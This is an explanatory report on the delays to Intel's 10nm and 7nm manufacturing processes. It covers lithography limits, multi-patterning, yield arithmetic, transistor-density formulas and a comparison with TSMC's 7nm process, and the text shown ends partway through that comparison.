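# Intel's 10nm and 7nm Delays: Physical Limits, Execution and the Returns to Chip Research

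## How chip generations are made and why each is harder to make than the last

Intel, the American company whose processors run most of the world's personal computers, led the world in chip manufacturing until the second half of the 2010s. Then its "10nm" manufacturing process, planned for 2016, reached volume production only in 2019, and its "7nm" process fell a year behind schedule. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC took the lead with a smaller research budget. Intel's delays happened partly because chipmaking had been getting physically harder for every firm, and probably also because Intel made bad choices. How much each cause contributed also matters to economists, who often use chipmaking to estimate how much progress a given amount of research produces. When a firm spends heavily on research and makes little progress, the totals don't show which cause was responsible.

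A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries up to billions of transistors, which are electrical switches, under a dozen or so layers of metal wiring. Manufacturers build chips layer by layer on a wafer, a thin silicon disc that holds hundreds of chips. The central tool is the lithography machine. *Lithography principles*, by ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced of these machines, describes it as essentially a projection system. Light shines through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer, and lenses shrink the image onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The machine then moves the wafer slightly and prints the next copy. Other machines etch the printed pattern into the material below or fill it with metal, and the wafer returns to the lithography machine for its next layer.

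### What the name of a node measures

A process node is one generation of this technology, such as "22nm" or "10nm". According to Samuel Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense*, the number used to measure two dimensions that stayed roughly equal through the 1970s and 1980s: the length of a transistor's gate (the part that switches the current) and half the distance from one metal wire to the next. Engineers shrank both by about 30 per cent per generation, so the same circuit took up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and a chip of the same size could hold about twice as many transistors. This doubling is called Moore's law, after Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore.

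In the mid-1990s, gate length and wire half-pitch stopped matching because chipmakers shrank gates faster than everything else to gain speed. Transistors of the 130nm node had 70nm gates. When Intel reached 22nm in 2011, its gates were 26nm long, its wires had a half-pitch of 40nm, and the upright silicon fins that carried the current were 8nm wide, so none of these dimensions matched the node's name. Intel (2024) tells customers that the industry stopped matching names to dimensions many years ago.

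Engineers instead measure pitch, the distance from one repeated feature to the next. Gate pitch is measured between transistors and metal pitch between wires. Multiplying the two gives a decent first estimate of the smallest area a transistor can occupy. Intel's 10nm process has a gate pitch of 54nm. Its 18A process of 2025 (18 ångströms, or 1.8nm) has a gate pitch of 50nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. Gate pitch therefore shrank by 7 per cent between the two processes, while the number in the name fell by more than four fifths.

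Chips did get denser in between, mainly because designers rearranged the standard blocks of a few transistors, called cells, from which they assemble a circuit. A cell at Intel's 10nm is 272nm tall and a dense one at 18A is 160nm tall. Pitch alone misses such gains, so the better yardstick is transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre. Mark Bohr, then Intel's head of process architecture, proposed a way to calculate it in a 2017 statement, which appears in full in Pell's *Intel on Moore's Law*. His formula weights a very small cell, the four-transistor NAND gate, against a large one, the scan flip-flop:

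density = 0.6 × (NAND transistors ÷ NAND area) + 0.4 × (flip-flop transistors ÷ flip-flop area)

WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* calculates the transistor density of Intel's 10nm process. The NAND gate is 272nm tall and three gate pitches (162nm) wide, so its four transistors fit in 44,064 square nanometres, or 90.8 million transistors per square millimetre. The flip-flop's density is about 121 million, and the weighted average of the two is about 103 million. Intel's own figure is 100.8 million.

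WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 7nm HD and HP Cells, 2nd Gen 7nm* gives the density of TSMC's 7nm process as 91.2 million transistors per square millimetre. Intel's "10nm" is slightly denser, and the two belong to the same generation. TSMC's own "10nm" packs about half as many transistors as Intel's into the same area. Comparing the companies by process name therefore makes Intel look a full generation further behind than it was.

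Bohr had a motive, since Intel was claiming a three-year lead at the time and its rivals' process names obscured it. He was still right about the names. But his formula describes the densest cells a process offers, and real chips also use looser, faster ones (TSMC's high-performance 7nm cells reach only about 65 million transistors per square millimeter). It also leaves out the memory that fills much of a modern processor, and a density figure doesn't show whether a factory can make the chips at a profit.

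### How fine a pattern one exposure can print

The smallest pattern that a lithography machine can print follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML gives for the smallest feature size. For a dense row of lines that size is the half-pitch:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The wavelength is that of the light, and the numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can collect. The factor k1 covers everything else: the angle of the illumination, corrections to the mask, and the chemistry of the coating. Engineers can reduce k1 by improving these, but its physical limit is 0.25.

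From the 2000s on, the industry's best machines used deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193nm, and a film of water between lens and wafer raised the numerical aperture to 1.35. With a k1 of 0.28, the half-pitch is 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or 40nm, for a pitch of 80nm. There was little room to shrink this further, because the optics already stand more than 1.2 metres tall and weigh over a tonne, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, and even at the physical limit of k1 the half-pitch would be 36nm.

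Factories cannot operate at the physical limit. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2.0* (2015), a joint forecast by engineers from across the industry, puts the practical limit at 40nm. At 36nm, the slightest error in focus or dose would spoil the print, and the machine could not form line ends or bends. The roadmap calls these limits "cliffs". TSMC later achieved a pitch of 76nm with a single exposure, which implies a k1 of about 0.27 and left very little room for further reduction.

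The tightest wires in Intel's 22nm node had a pitch of 80nm, exactly the limit of what lithography could print in a single exposure. Making finer wires required some method other than sharpening the image.

### Making one pattern in several steps

It came from multi-patterning, which means building one fine pattern out of several exposures or processing steps. For straight parallel lines the standard method is self-aligned double patterning (SADP):

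1. The lithography machine prints a row of temporary lines, called mandrels, at a pitch of 80nm.
2. A deposition tool coats everything with a thin, even film.
3. An etching tool strips the film from all flat surfaces, so that it survives only as "spacers" on the two sides of each mandrel.
4. Another etch removes the mandrels. Two spacers now stand where each mandrel was, at a pitch of 40nm.
5. The spacers serve as the stencil for etching the layer below.

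Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats the spacer process. The first spacers serve as mandrels for a second set, which reduces the pitch to 20nm. The lines still need only one exposure, with two spacer depositions, as Applied Materials' *Advanced Patterning* notes. In practice, factories use pitches well above 20nm, and SemiWiki puts the usable pitch nearer 30nm.

If the mandrels print at the wrong width, the gaps between spacers become uneven, and the same error matters more when the gaps are smaller. In double patterning with mandrels 20nm wide and spacers 20nm thick, every gap should be 20nm. If the mandrels print 2nm too wide, the gaps where they stood are 22nm and the gaps in between are 18nm. This 10 per cent error, which engineers call pitch walking, alternates across the whole chip. In quadruple patterning the final gaps should be 10nm, so the same 2nm error in the first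 mandrel produces gaps of 12nm and 8nm, an error of 20 per cent. Any error in the thickness of either spacer film adds to this.

Spacers also produce only long unbroken lines, but a circuit needs short pieces of wire. The factory therefore prints extra "cut" patterns to break up the lines, each with its own mask. At a pitch of 20nm, a cut has to go through one line and leave its neighbours whole, and cuts that lie close together cannot share an exposure, so one finely wired layer may need several cut masks.

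Holes are harder to pattern than lines. Chips need billions of them to connect one layer of wiring with the next, and splitting a dense array of holes over two exposures shrinks its pitch by only about 30 per cent, against 50 per cent for lines. Halving the pitch of holes takes four exposures. ITRS expected in 2015 that holes would need more than four by 2019. Intel passed four sooner. *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019* (Shilov, 2018) reports that Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, told analysts in April 2018 that some features of the 10nm process took up to six exposures.

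Each additional mask has to line up with the patterns already on the chip. Suppose every mask lands within about 3nm of its target. Two masks aligned to the same earlier layer will miss each other by about 4nm, because the two independent errors combine to about 1.4 times the size of one. That hardly matters when wires are 40nm wide, but it is close to half the width of a 10nm wire. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2023), the successor to the ITRS forecasts, allots misalignment 40 per cent of the total error that engineers can allow in an edge's position. In 2015, the ITRS had already identified the main difficulty as keeping all the tolerances under control at once, more than the extra processing itself.

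But the extra processing takes time. A typical factory needs 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*. A 28nm chip has 40 to 50 layers and a 14nm or 10nm chip about 60, and the forecast for 7nm was 80 to 85. At that rate, a 28nm wafer takes 40 to 75 days and a 7nm wafer would take 80 to 128.

Longer production times slow research as well as deliveries. An engineer who changes an early step has to wait until the wafer is finished to see the effect on complete chips. Running one trial after another, she could do this five to nine times a year at 28nm, but only three or four times at 7nm. Factories partly make up for this by running many trials in parallel, rushing test wafers through and testing short stretches of the process alone, but some faults show up only in the complete chip.

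### Yield

A process that can print the right pattern is still useless if too few chips work. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that do. The simplest model treats defects as specks scattered at random, each of which kills the chip it lands on. If the defect density is the average number of such specks per square centimetre, then the chance that a chip escapes all of them is:

yield = exp(−chip area × defect density)

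At a defect density of 0.5 per square centimetre, a phone chip of 1 square centimetre has a yield of exp(−0.5), or 61 per cent, which is poor but high enough that a company could sell the chip. A large server processor of 6 square centimetres has a yield of exp(−3), or 5 per cent, at the same defect density, which makes the process useless for it. If the defect density falls to 0.1, the yields rise to 90 per cent for the phone chip and 55 per cent for the server processor. Whether a process is ready therefore depends on what the company wants to make with it, and a firm that starts with small chips can start earlier.

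Defects add up over layers. If each of 60 layers contributes 0.002 defects per square centimetre, the total is 0.12 and the large chip yields 49 per cent. With 85 equally clean layers, the total is 0.17 and the yield falls to 36 per cent. The factory would have to cut defects per layer by 30 per cent to keep the yield at 49 per cent. Features are also shrinking, so specks that were once too small to matter now ruin chips. According to IEEE, factories using the newer kind of lithography described next have been achieving an improvement of 20 per cent or less per node.

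The formula covers only random specks. A slightly misaligned mask, or a shape that prints badly every time, can ruin chips across a whole wafer, and cleaning does not prevent these faults. Multi-patterning also makes them more likely.

### The way out: a shorter wavelength

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5nm. The first production machines have a numerical aperture of only 0.33, but the short wavelength more than offsets this. With a k1 of 0.35, the half-pitch is 0.35 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33, or 14.3nm, and the pitch is about 29nm.

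| Method | Finest pitch of lines | Exposures for the lines | Spacer depositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, single exposure | 80nm | 1 | 0 |
| DUV, double patterning | 40nm | 1 | 1 |
| DUV, quadruple patterning | 20nm in theory, about 30nm in practice | 1 | 2 |
| EUV, single exposure | 29nm | 1 | 0 |

The table makes DUV look better than it is because it leaves out the cuts and holes. An EUV machine can print many wiring patterns whole, including their breaks and bends, and can use one exposure for holes that would take three or four with DUV.

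The industry had long wanted to use EUV lithography but could not get it to work at factory speed. Glass and air absorb EUV light, so the machine has to use mirrors in a vacuum. Engineers chose a wavelength of 13.5nm because good mirrors existed for it, but they had no good light source. They eventually built one that fires a laser at droplets of tin to make a glowing plasma. According to ITRS, it was still too dim in 2013 for much beyond testing the machines themselves. In 2015 customers were getting several hundred wafers a day out of an EUV machine, while a DUV machine could process several thousand, and the EUV machines were available only 55 to 60 per cent of the time. ITRS thought they might be ready for production in 2018.

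Any company planning to ship a new node in 2016, as Intel was, had to use deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, but it could choose how far to push it. Double patterning can produce wires at a 40nm pitch. Intel chose a 36nm pitch for its 10nm process, which requires quadruple patterning.

An EUV photon carries about 14 times the energy of a DUV photon, so the same dose of light contains far fewer photons, and they land unevenly. This created a new problem, because uneven light occasionally leaves a hole unopened or makes two lines run together. A higher dose helps, and IEEE expects the necessary dose to triple over four nodes, but more light per wafer also means fewer wafers per hour. By 2023 IEEE had concluded that factories would keep using multi-patterning alongside EUV, and would probably start to double-pattern EUV itself.

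### Intel's two-year record

Intel started production on a new node every two years from 1999 to 2011. Shilov lists 180nm in 1999, 130nm in 2001, 90nm in 2003, 65nm in 2005, 45nm in 2007, 32nm in 2009 and 22nm in 2011. If each of these six steps had doubled the number of transistors per square millimetre, as the node names implied, density would have risen 64-fold.

In the early 2000s, shrinking transistors alone stopped making them faster. Intel had to stretch the silicon crystal so that current would flow more easily, then replace the insulating material under the gate, and at 22nm stand the transistor's channel upright as a fin. Each of these was a new invention that had to work in mass production by a fixed date. Rising difficulty therefore cannot fully explain the later delays, because difficulty had been rising all along and Intel had kept to its schedule. Stacy Smith, who ran Intel's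 manufacturing, made a similar point in 2017, when the 10nm process was already late. In a statement that Pell also reprints, he wrote that every node was harder and more expensive than the last, and that Intel had got past every supposed limit so far.

In 2007 Intel turned the rhythm of new process nodes into a product plan called "tick-tock". In a tick, it moved an existing processor design onto a new node. In the tock, about a year later, it launched a new design on that node, which by then worked. Engineers never had to debug a new process and a new design at the same time, and computer makers could count on something new every year. The plan also tied Intel's designs to its factories, because a design drawn for a new node could not easily be moved back to the old one. A late node would therefore delay the processors designed for it.

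Intel first fell behind schedule at 14nm, the first node with wiring too fine to print with a single DUV exposure. The node entered production in 2014, three years after 22nm. In 2016 Intel replaced tick-tock with a plan to release three product generations on each node.

Three years has since become the usual interval between new nodes across the industry, with smaller improvements in between, according to Tom's Hardware. At that pace, Intel's 10nm process would have followed 14nm in 2017. It reached volume production in 2019, so by this rough benchmark about two years of the delay go beyond the industry-wide slowdown.

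## Intel's 10nm process: what was attempted and why it was late

The trouble started one node earlier, at 14nm. In October 2013 Krzanich delayed the launch of Broadwell, the first 14nm processor, to the first quarter of 2014. The Register's *Krzanich* (2013) quotes him as calling the problem "simply a defect density issue". He said engineers added fixes in groups, sometimes six or seven at once, then ran the process to see the effect. The tightest wires at 14nm, with a pitch of 52nm, were also the first that Intel had to double-pattern in mass production.

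According to MacSurfer, Murthy Renduchintala, then Intel's chief engineering officer, told a JP Morgan conference in 2018 that Intel had defined the "recipe" for 10nm in early 2014, when 14nm production was just starting. Intel aimed for an even bigger gain in density than at 14nm, again without EUV lithography. It therefore raised its ambitions when it had hardly any experience of mass-producing double-patterned wiring, and a few months after its first attempt had run late.

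### Bigger steps to make up for slower ones

Mistry (2017), who co-directed development of Intel's processor manufacturing processes, explained Intel's ambitious density target in *10 nm technology leadership*, slides for an Intel event. Nodes would come more than two years apart, but each would more than double transistor density, so the average pace would stay the same. Intel called this "hyper scaling". Density had risen about 2.5-fold at 14nm, from 15.3 to 37.5 million transistors per square millimetre, and would rise 2.7-fold at 10nm, to 100.8 million.

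A 2.7-fold gain is 1.43 doublings, which should take 2.9 years at one doubling every two years. If 10nm had followed 14nm in 2017, Intel would have been on trend despite the longer gap. The process reached volume production in 2019 instead, so the gain took five years, or one doubling every 3.5 years.

Cost also pushed Intel towards a bigger increase in density. A transistor's cost is its area multiplied by the cost per square millimetre of chip. Multi-patterning raises the cost per square millimetre, so the area has to fall further to compensate. Suppose, for illustration, that the extra steps make each square millimetre 30 per cent more expensive. Doubling the density then cuts the cost per transistor by only 35 per cent (1.3 ÷ 2 = 0.65), while a 2.7-fold gain cuts it by 52 per cent, slightly more than a normal node used to.

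The rising difficulty of chipmaking contributed to the ambition that Intel later blamed for the delay. New nodes were arriving more slowly and wafers were getting more expensive, which gave Intel reason to attempt a larger improvement with each node, though this was harder to achieve. Intel could instead have taken smaller steps, as the foundries did. Krzanich put their usual gain at 1.5 to 2 times per node, and a company that takes smaller steps has fewer new things to get working at each one.

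### What went into the process

Intel shrank all the main dimensions of its circuits:

| | 14nm | 10nm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | 42nm | 34nm | 0.81 |
| Gate pitch | 70nm | 54nm | 0.77 |
| Minimum metal pitch | 52nm | 36nm | 0.69 |
| Height of the densest cells | 399nm | 272nm | 0.68 |

The fins and the two lowest layers of wiring, which had pitches of 40nm and 36nm, needed quadruple patterning. The next four layers of wiring, at 44nm to 52nm, needed only double patterning, and everything from 84nm upwards needed only a single exposure, according to AnandTech's *Intel’s 10nm Cannon Lake Silicon Design*.

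The fins were easier to pattern than the wiring, because fins are long parallel lines, which suits spacers, while wiring needs many more cuts. WikiChip Fuse describes how Intel printed a first pattern at a pitch of 136nm, halved the pitch to 68nm with one set of spacers and halved it again to 34nm with another. Compared with double patterning, this adds three etches and one deposition but no exposure. The tolerances are still tight, since an Intel fin is 7nm wide and an error of 1nm changes its width by a seventh.

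The smaller cell height and gate pitch together reduced cell area to about 0.53 of its previous value (0.68 × 0.77), an ordinary step for a new node. The rest of the gain came from two layout changes.

At 10nm, Intel reduced the number of dummy gates between neighbouring cells from two to one. These inactive gates isolate cells from each other, and at 14nm each cell had its own at both ends. Sharing one narrows a two-input NAND, which has two working gates, from four gate pitches to three, a saving of 25 per cent. Larger cells save proportionally less, and Mistry put the overall benefit at about 20 per cent. Microscope images show a deep trench where the remaining dummy gate would be. If the trench does not fully separate the fins on either side, current can leak between the cells. But WikiChip Fuse points out that Samsung had done something very similar in its own 10nm process, so this probably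 did not cause Intel's delay.

**Contact over active gate.** Every transistor gate needs a metal contact from above. Normally the gate extends sideways over insulating material and the contact lands there, safely away from the transistor's other contacts. Intel placed it directly over the working part of the transistor, which saved about another 10 per cent of area but put the gate contact right next to the others, where it could cause a short circuit. To prevent this, Intel capped the gate with silicon nitride and the neighbouring contacts with silicon carbide, so that an etch that opens one cap leaves the other intact. This takes one additional etch, one deposition and one polish. If a cap is too thin, or the etch cuts into the wrong one, the transistor shorts.

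AnandTech reported that the technique worked less reliably than Intel had expected. It gathered from conversations that the first 10nm chips ran properly either slowly at low power or fast at very high power, but not in between. Intel had not confirmed this.

Multiplying the gains gives 0.53 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.38. Intel's own figure is 0.37, which corresponds to a 2.7-fold increase in density.

### Why some sources say 2.26

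AnandTech also gives a gain of 2.26 for the same step. Using figures from a 2018 conference, it lists the original 14nm process at 44.67 million transistors per square millimetre and a later version, 14nm++, at 37.22 million. The 10nm figure of 100.8 million is 2.26 times the first density and 2.7 times the second.

Intel's 2.7 figure cannot come from comparing 10nm with the loosened 14nm++ process, because Intel's *14 nm technology fact sheet* gives 37.5 million for the original 14nm process, with its gate pitch of 70nm. The two densities could suggest that Intel used the looser process to flatter 10nm, since SemiWiki reports that 14nm++ widened the gate pitch from 70nm to 84nm, and 84 ÷ 70 is exactly the ratio between them.

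The dummy gates probably explain the discrepancy. A 14nm NAND gate is 399nm tall, which gives 35.8 million transistors per square millimetre if it is four gate pitches wide and 47.7 million if it is three. NAND gates have a weight of 0.6 in Intel's formula, so counting them one pitch too narrow adds about 7.2 million to the result. That raises 37.5 million to 44.7 million, almost exactly the higher figure. A NAND gate is three pitches wide at 10nm but not at 14nm, so 2.7 is the better estimate of the density increase Intel attempted.

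### Cobalt

Intel also replaced tungsten with cobalt in the contacts to the transistors. According to WikiChip Fuse, this reduced the resistance along the contacts by 60 per cent. Intel replaced copper with cobalt in the two lowest layers of wiring.

Cobalt's resistivity is almost four times that of copper, but a cobalt wire needs a thinner lining, which leaves more room for metal. A copper wire's lining keeps the copper from spreading into the surrounding material, and it doesn't shrink in proportion to the wire. At a pitch of 36nm, a wire is about 18nm wide. If the lining takes up 4nm on each side (an invented but plausible figure), only 10nm of copper remains. Cobalt needs a lining of about 1nm on each side, which leaves 16nm of metal.

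That alone does not make up for a fourfold difference in resistivity. But copper has a second problem. Its electrons normally travel about 40nm between collisions, so in a 10nm channel they keep hitting the walls, which raises the resistance. Cobalt's electrons travel less than 10nm between collisions, so the walls affect them less. The main benefits Intel reported were that resistance between one layer and the next fell by half, and that the wires withstood electromigration, in which the current knocks atoms out of place until the wire breaks, five to ten times better.

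TechInsights' *Intel 10nm Logic Process Analysis* (2018), a teardown of a laptop processor, confirmed that Intel had used cobalt in the chip's wiring. It also found ruthenium, another metal new to chip wiring, which Intel had not disclosed. TechInsights called the 10nm process the first to use cobalt for wiring of this kind. Intel therefore had to learn how to fill billions of very narrow trenches with cobalt, without leaving gaps, in the same two layers where it was using quadruple patterning for the first time.

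Intel's 10nm process combined five new techniques, which was itself a risk: quadruple-patterned wiring, cobalt wires, cobalt contacts, contact over active gate and the single dummy gate. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being ready on time, and any one of them could delay the whole node, the chance that all five would be ready was 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is invented to illustrate how a node can be more likely than not to be late even when each technique is likely to be on time.

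### How the date moved from 2016 to 2019

Intel originally planned to ship its first 10nm processors in the second half of 2016. In July 2015 it told analysts that its last two nodes had each taken closer to 2.5 years than two, and moved the first 10nm product, Cannon Lake, to the second half of 2017. To fill the gap, it added another 14nm product, Kaby Lake. Krzanich blamed lithography and the growing number of multi-patterning steps (CDRinfo, 2015). The same report's estimate that 10nm would need triple patterning on three to five wiring layers turned out to be optimistic.

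In January 2017 Intel demonstrated a computer with a Cannon Lake processor. In March Mistry still said 10nm manufacturing was on track to start in the second half of the year. A year later the schedule had slipped again. Shilov reports that Intel confirmed in January 2018 that it had begun shipping Cannon Lake in small volumes, but refused to name the customer.

On 26 April 2018, the day it reported its best first quarter ever, Intel postponed 10nm volume production from the second half of 2018 to 2019. Krzanich would not say which half of 2019. Laptops with Ice Lake, the next family of 10nm processors, started shipping in September 2019.

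Intel first shipped 10nm chips a little more than a year late and reached volume production about three years late. Krzanich said repeatedly on the April call that Intel was already shipping 10nm chips, which was true, but few people could buy one.

### Intel's explanation

Krzanich gave two reasons on that call. The first was the lack of EUV. He called 10nm the last technology without it and said that the amount of multi-patterning was causing defects. Some features took four to six patterning steps. The second was the density target. Intel had aimed to increase density by a factor of 2.7 at 10nm, after 2.4 at 14nm, while the rest of the industry typically aimed for 1.5 to 2. For its 7nm process, Intel planned to use EUV and return to a target of 2.4.

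In the best-known line of the call, Krzanich admitted that Intel "bit off a little too much in this case". He was replying to Chris Danely, an analyst at Citigroup, according to the transcript, Intel's *INTC Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018). A separate transcript with a Chinese translation, Intel's *英特爾 (INTC) 2018 Q1 法說會逐字稿* (2018), also attributes the line to Krzanich, as does Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 10nm Is Broken, Delayed Until 2019*, which words it slightly differently. HEXUS (2018) mistakenly attributed it to the chief financial officer.

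Renduchintala gave much the same account at the JP Morgan conference. He said Intel had wanted a 2.7-fold gain without EUV, which forced it to use quadruple patterning, a technique he called complex and time-consuming.

The part of the explanation about multi-patterning is credible. Krzanich gave it in 2015, long before the worst of the delay, and it fits the way errors build up over several masks. The fixes he described in 2018 also concerned etching, lithography and cleaning, the steps that multi-patterning repeats.

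The density target is a weaker explanation. Krzanich's figure of a 2.4-fold density increase for 14nm comes from Intel's transistor-counting formula. But Intel also published how much the area of a given circuit shrank, and Mistry's slides show the same factor, 0.37, for both 14nm and 10nm. If the size of the step had been the problem, 14nm should have been just as late.

A pseudonymous post on AnandTech's forum, *Intel's 10nm was definitely NOT too ambitious*, argues that Intel shrank its pitches less at 10nm than it had at 14nm. At 14nm the whole density gain came from smaller pitches, with fins going from 60nm to 42nm, gates from 90nm to 70nm and wires from 80nm to 52nm. At 10nm new layout techniques supplied part of the gain. The post adds that TSMC was already in volume production with the same gate pitch, finer fins and a minimum metal pitch of 40nm, which was loose enough for double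 patterning. The cause of Intel's delay should therefore be something that TSMC did not attempt, and the post names the quadruple-patterned wires and the cobalt as the likely causes.

Its author calls these "my own guesses", and outsiders cannot check the one about cobalt because Intel used cobalt wires and quadruple-patterned wires in the same two layers. If those layers failed, an outsider could not tell whether the pattern or the metal was at fault. Intel, which had the defect data, said that multi-patterning hurt its yields and did not name cobalt as a cause. But Krzanich told analysts that he was trying not to go too deep into the technology, so his silence about cobalt does not rule it out as a cause. Intel confirmed that it used cobalt, but the claim that cobalt delayed the process remains an inference.

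According to the post, Intel didn't need a 36nm wire pitch to reach its headline density. The height of Intel's densest cell is eight fin pitches (8 × 34 = 272nm), and its width depends on the gate pitch. The 36nm wires run parallel to the gates and affect neither dimension. TSMC made a slightly smaller cell with a metal pitch of 40nm. The author guesses that Intel chose 36nm to get the most performance out of cobalt.

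Intel may have chosen 36nm for a more ordinary reason. At that pitch, exactly three wires fit above every two gates (3 × 36 = 2 × 54), which gives designers more room to connect closely packed cells. That could make real chips denser, even though the formula doesn't include this effect. But the wires and gates line up only at every second gate, which created extra work. According to AnandTech, Intel drew every cell in two versions, one for each alignment, and said that this could add 5 to 10 per cent to density. If the 36nm pitch brought only a gain of about that size, it took a lot of effort for a small improvement.

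On the April call, Timothy Arcuri of UBS suspected a flaw in the cell design and asked why Intel didn't skip 10nm altogether. Krzanich replied that the design must be sound because Intel was shipping products. This is a weak argument, since a marginal design can work on some chips and fail on most. He gave better reasons for not skipping 10nm, saying that Intel would carry what it learned there over to 7nm, as it had from 14nm to 10nm, and that about 80 per cent of its equipment could move between neighbouring nodes.

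Intel was also able to wait for better yields. Krzanich said that process and design improvements had raised the performance of 14nm products by more than 70 per cent since the first generation, and the company had just reported record first-quarter revenue. Renduchintala said that Intel would start mainstream 10nm production when the yields made economic sense. Some of the delay was therefore a commercial decision. A company with a weaker existing product might have accepted lower yields and started earlier, although Intel would hardly have faced this choice if the yields had been good.

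### Why the first 10nm chip was so small

The yield formula shows what Intel could sell in the meantime. The defect densities here are invented:

| Chip area | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.5 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² | 90% | 61% |
| 4 cm² | 67% | 14% |

When the defect density rises from 0.1 to 0.5, each working small chip costs about 1.5 times as much to make and each large one about five times as much, which favours starting with small chips.

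Cannon Lake was the smallest dual-core processor Intel had produced until then, with an area of 70.5 square millimetres, or about 0.7 cm², according to AnandTech. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, 70 per cent of the chips would work. Even at a terrible density of 2 defects per square centimetre, 24 per cent would work, whereas only about one in 3,000 chips of 4 cm² would work at that density. A process that is useless for server processors can therefore still be good enough for a token product, so investors could learn little from Cannon Lake shipments about how close Intel was to volume production.

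Intel released a single model, the Core i3-8121U, in May 2018 in a Lenovo laptop in China. The chip contained a graphics processor with 40 execution units, but Intel had disabled it, so the laptop needed a separate graphics chip. Disabling part of a chip is a common way to raise yield, because defects in the disabled part do no harm. Suppose, for illustration, that graphics take up half of the chip and that there are 2 defects per square centimetre. Then 24 per cent of the chips would work completely, but 49 per cent would have two working cores, so disabling the graphics would roughly double the number Intel could sell.

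Random defects don't explain everything. In this example, about half of the chips with working cores would also have working graphics, and Intel could have sold those at a higher price, but it never sold any. Perhaps the quantities were too small to justify a second model, but a fault may also have affected the graphics on nearly every chip. WikiChip's *IEDM 2018* lists graphics among the uses for Intel's densest cells, so a problem with the densest layouts would have shown up there first. This is consistent with the reports of trouble with contact over active gate, but it is far from proof.

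### The versions that reached volume

Ice Lake used a revised process that Intel then called 10nm+. Versions with two to four cores arrived in laptops in September 2019, and in October Intel announced the end of Cannon Lake. Intel kept making 14nm processors for desktops and more powerful laptops. Server versions of Ice Lake, with up to 40 cores, followed in April 2021, almost five years after the original target date for 10nm.

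Yield and speed are both likely reasons for this order. Server processors are large, which lowers their yield. AnandTech noticed that Intel's 2017 chart showed slower transistors at 10nm and 10nm+ than at 14nm++. The new processes used less power and fitted more into the same area, which suits thin laptops, but 14nm++ transistors were still better for desktop computers, where buyers pay for speed.

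Intel closed the gap with two further versions, 10nm SuperFin and 10nm Enhanced SuperFin (later renamed Intel 7). According to WikiChip's *A Look At Intel 4 Process Technology*, these versions added a faster transistor with a gate pitch of 60nm instead of 54nm, which reduced density by 10%.

This came on top of a choice that designers already had. Intel offered cells of three heights at 10nm, and taller cells have more fins, which carry more current but take up more room:

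| Cell type | Height | Transistor density (millions per mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| High density | 272nm | 100.8 |
| High performance | 340nm | 80.6 |
| Ultra-high performance | 408nm | 67.2 |

The cores of Alder Lake, a processor family made with Intel 7, use fast cells with the wider gate pitch. WikiChip puts their density at 60.5 million transistors per square millimetre, which matches the tallest cells at the looser pitch (67.2 × 0.9). These cores, which Intel sold in quantity on its refined 10nm process, therefore had only 60 per cent of the density it had taken so much risk to reach. This isn't a fair test of whether Intel met its target, because the densest cells were never meant for the fastest cores.

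## TSMC's 7nm process: similar density with the same light source

In April 2018, about a week before Krzanich postponed Intel's 10nm process to 2019, TSMC announced that its 7nm process had entered volume production. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. Its 7nm process packed transistors almost as densely as Intel's 10nm and also relied entirely on DUV lithography, so comparing the two is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on Intel's delay. TSMC reached volume production almost a year and a half before laptops with Intel's 10nm chips reached the shops.

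### How close the two processes were

WikiChip Fuse lists the pitches TSMC used in chips it sold, such as Apple's A12 phone processor. These pitches are slightly looser than the ones TSMC presented at a conference. The Intel dimensions come from Mistry.

| | TSMC 7nm | Intel 10nm |
|---|---|---|
| Volume production | April 2018 | 2019 |
| Fin pitch | 30nm | 34nm |
| Gate pitch | 57nm | 54nm |
| Minimum metal pitch | 40nm | 36nm |
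| Patterning of the finest wires | Double | Quadruple |
| Height of the densest cells | 240nm | 272nm |
| Transistor density (millions per mm²) | 91.2 | 100.8 |
| Area of the smallest memory cell | 0.027µm² | 0.0312µm² |

Intel's lead of about 10 per cent in density comes from its single dummy gate. *7nm, 5nm and 3nm Logic, current and projected processes* (Jones, 2018) gives the width of a NAND gate as three gate pitches with one dummy gate and four with two, and the width of a flip-flop as 19 with one and 20 with two. TSMC kept two dummy gates, so its NAND gate takes up 54,720 square nanometres (240 × 4 × 57), 24 per cent more than Intel's. But its flip-flop takes up 273,600 square nanometres (240 × 20 × 57), 2 per cent less than Intel's 279,072 (272 × 19 × 54), because the extra gate pitch adds a third to the width of a NAND gate but only about 5 per cent to that of a flip-flop. The calculation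 doesn't take Intel's finer wires into account.

The forum post *Intel's 10nm was definitely NOT too ambitious* gives 78.4 million transistors per square millimetre as a lower bound for TSMC's density. It multiplies Intel's measurement of TSMC's 10nm process, 48.1 million, by TSMC's stated gain of 1.63. The cell dimensions support the higher figure, since they give about 93 million if TSMC's flip-flop has as many transistors as Intel's.

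Intel's memory cell, however, is 16 per cent larger than TSMC's. According to WikiChip, TSMC has described a typical phone chip as 60 per cent logic, 30 per cent memory and 10 per cent analogue circuits. If those are shares of the area and the analogue part stays the same size, moving the chip from TSMC's 7nm to Intel's 10nm would shrink the logic from 60 to 54 units of area and enlarge the memory from 30 to 35. The whole chip would go from 100 units to 99. Jones also concluded that neither process was significantly denser.

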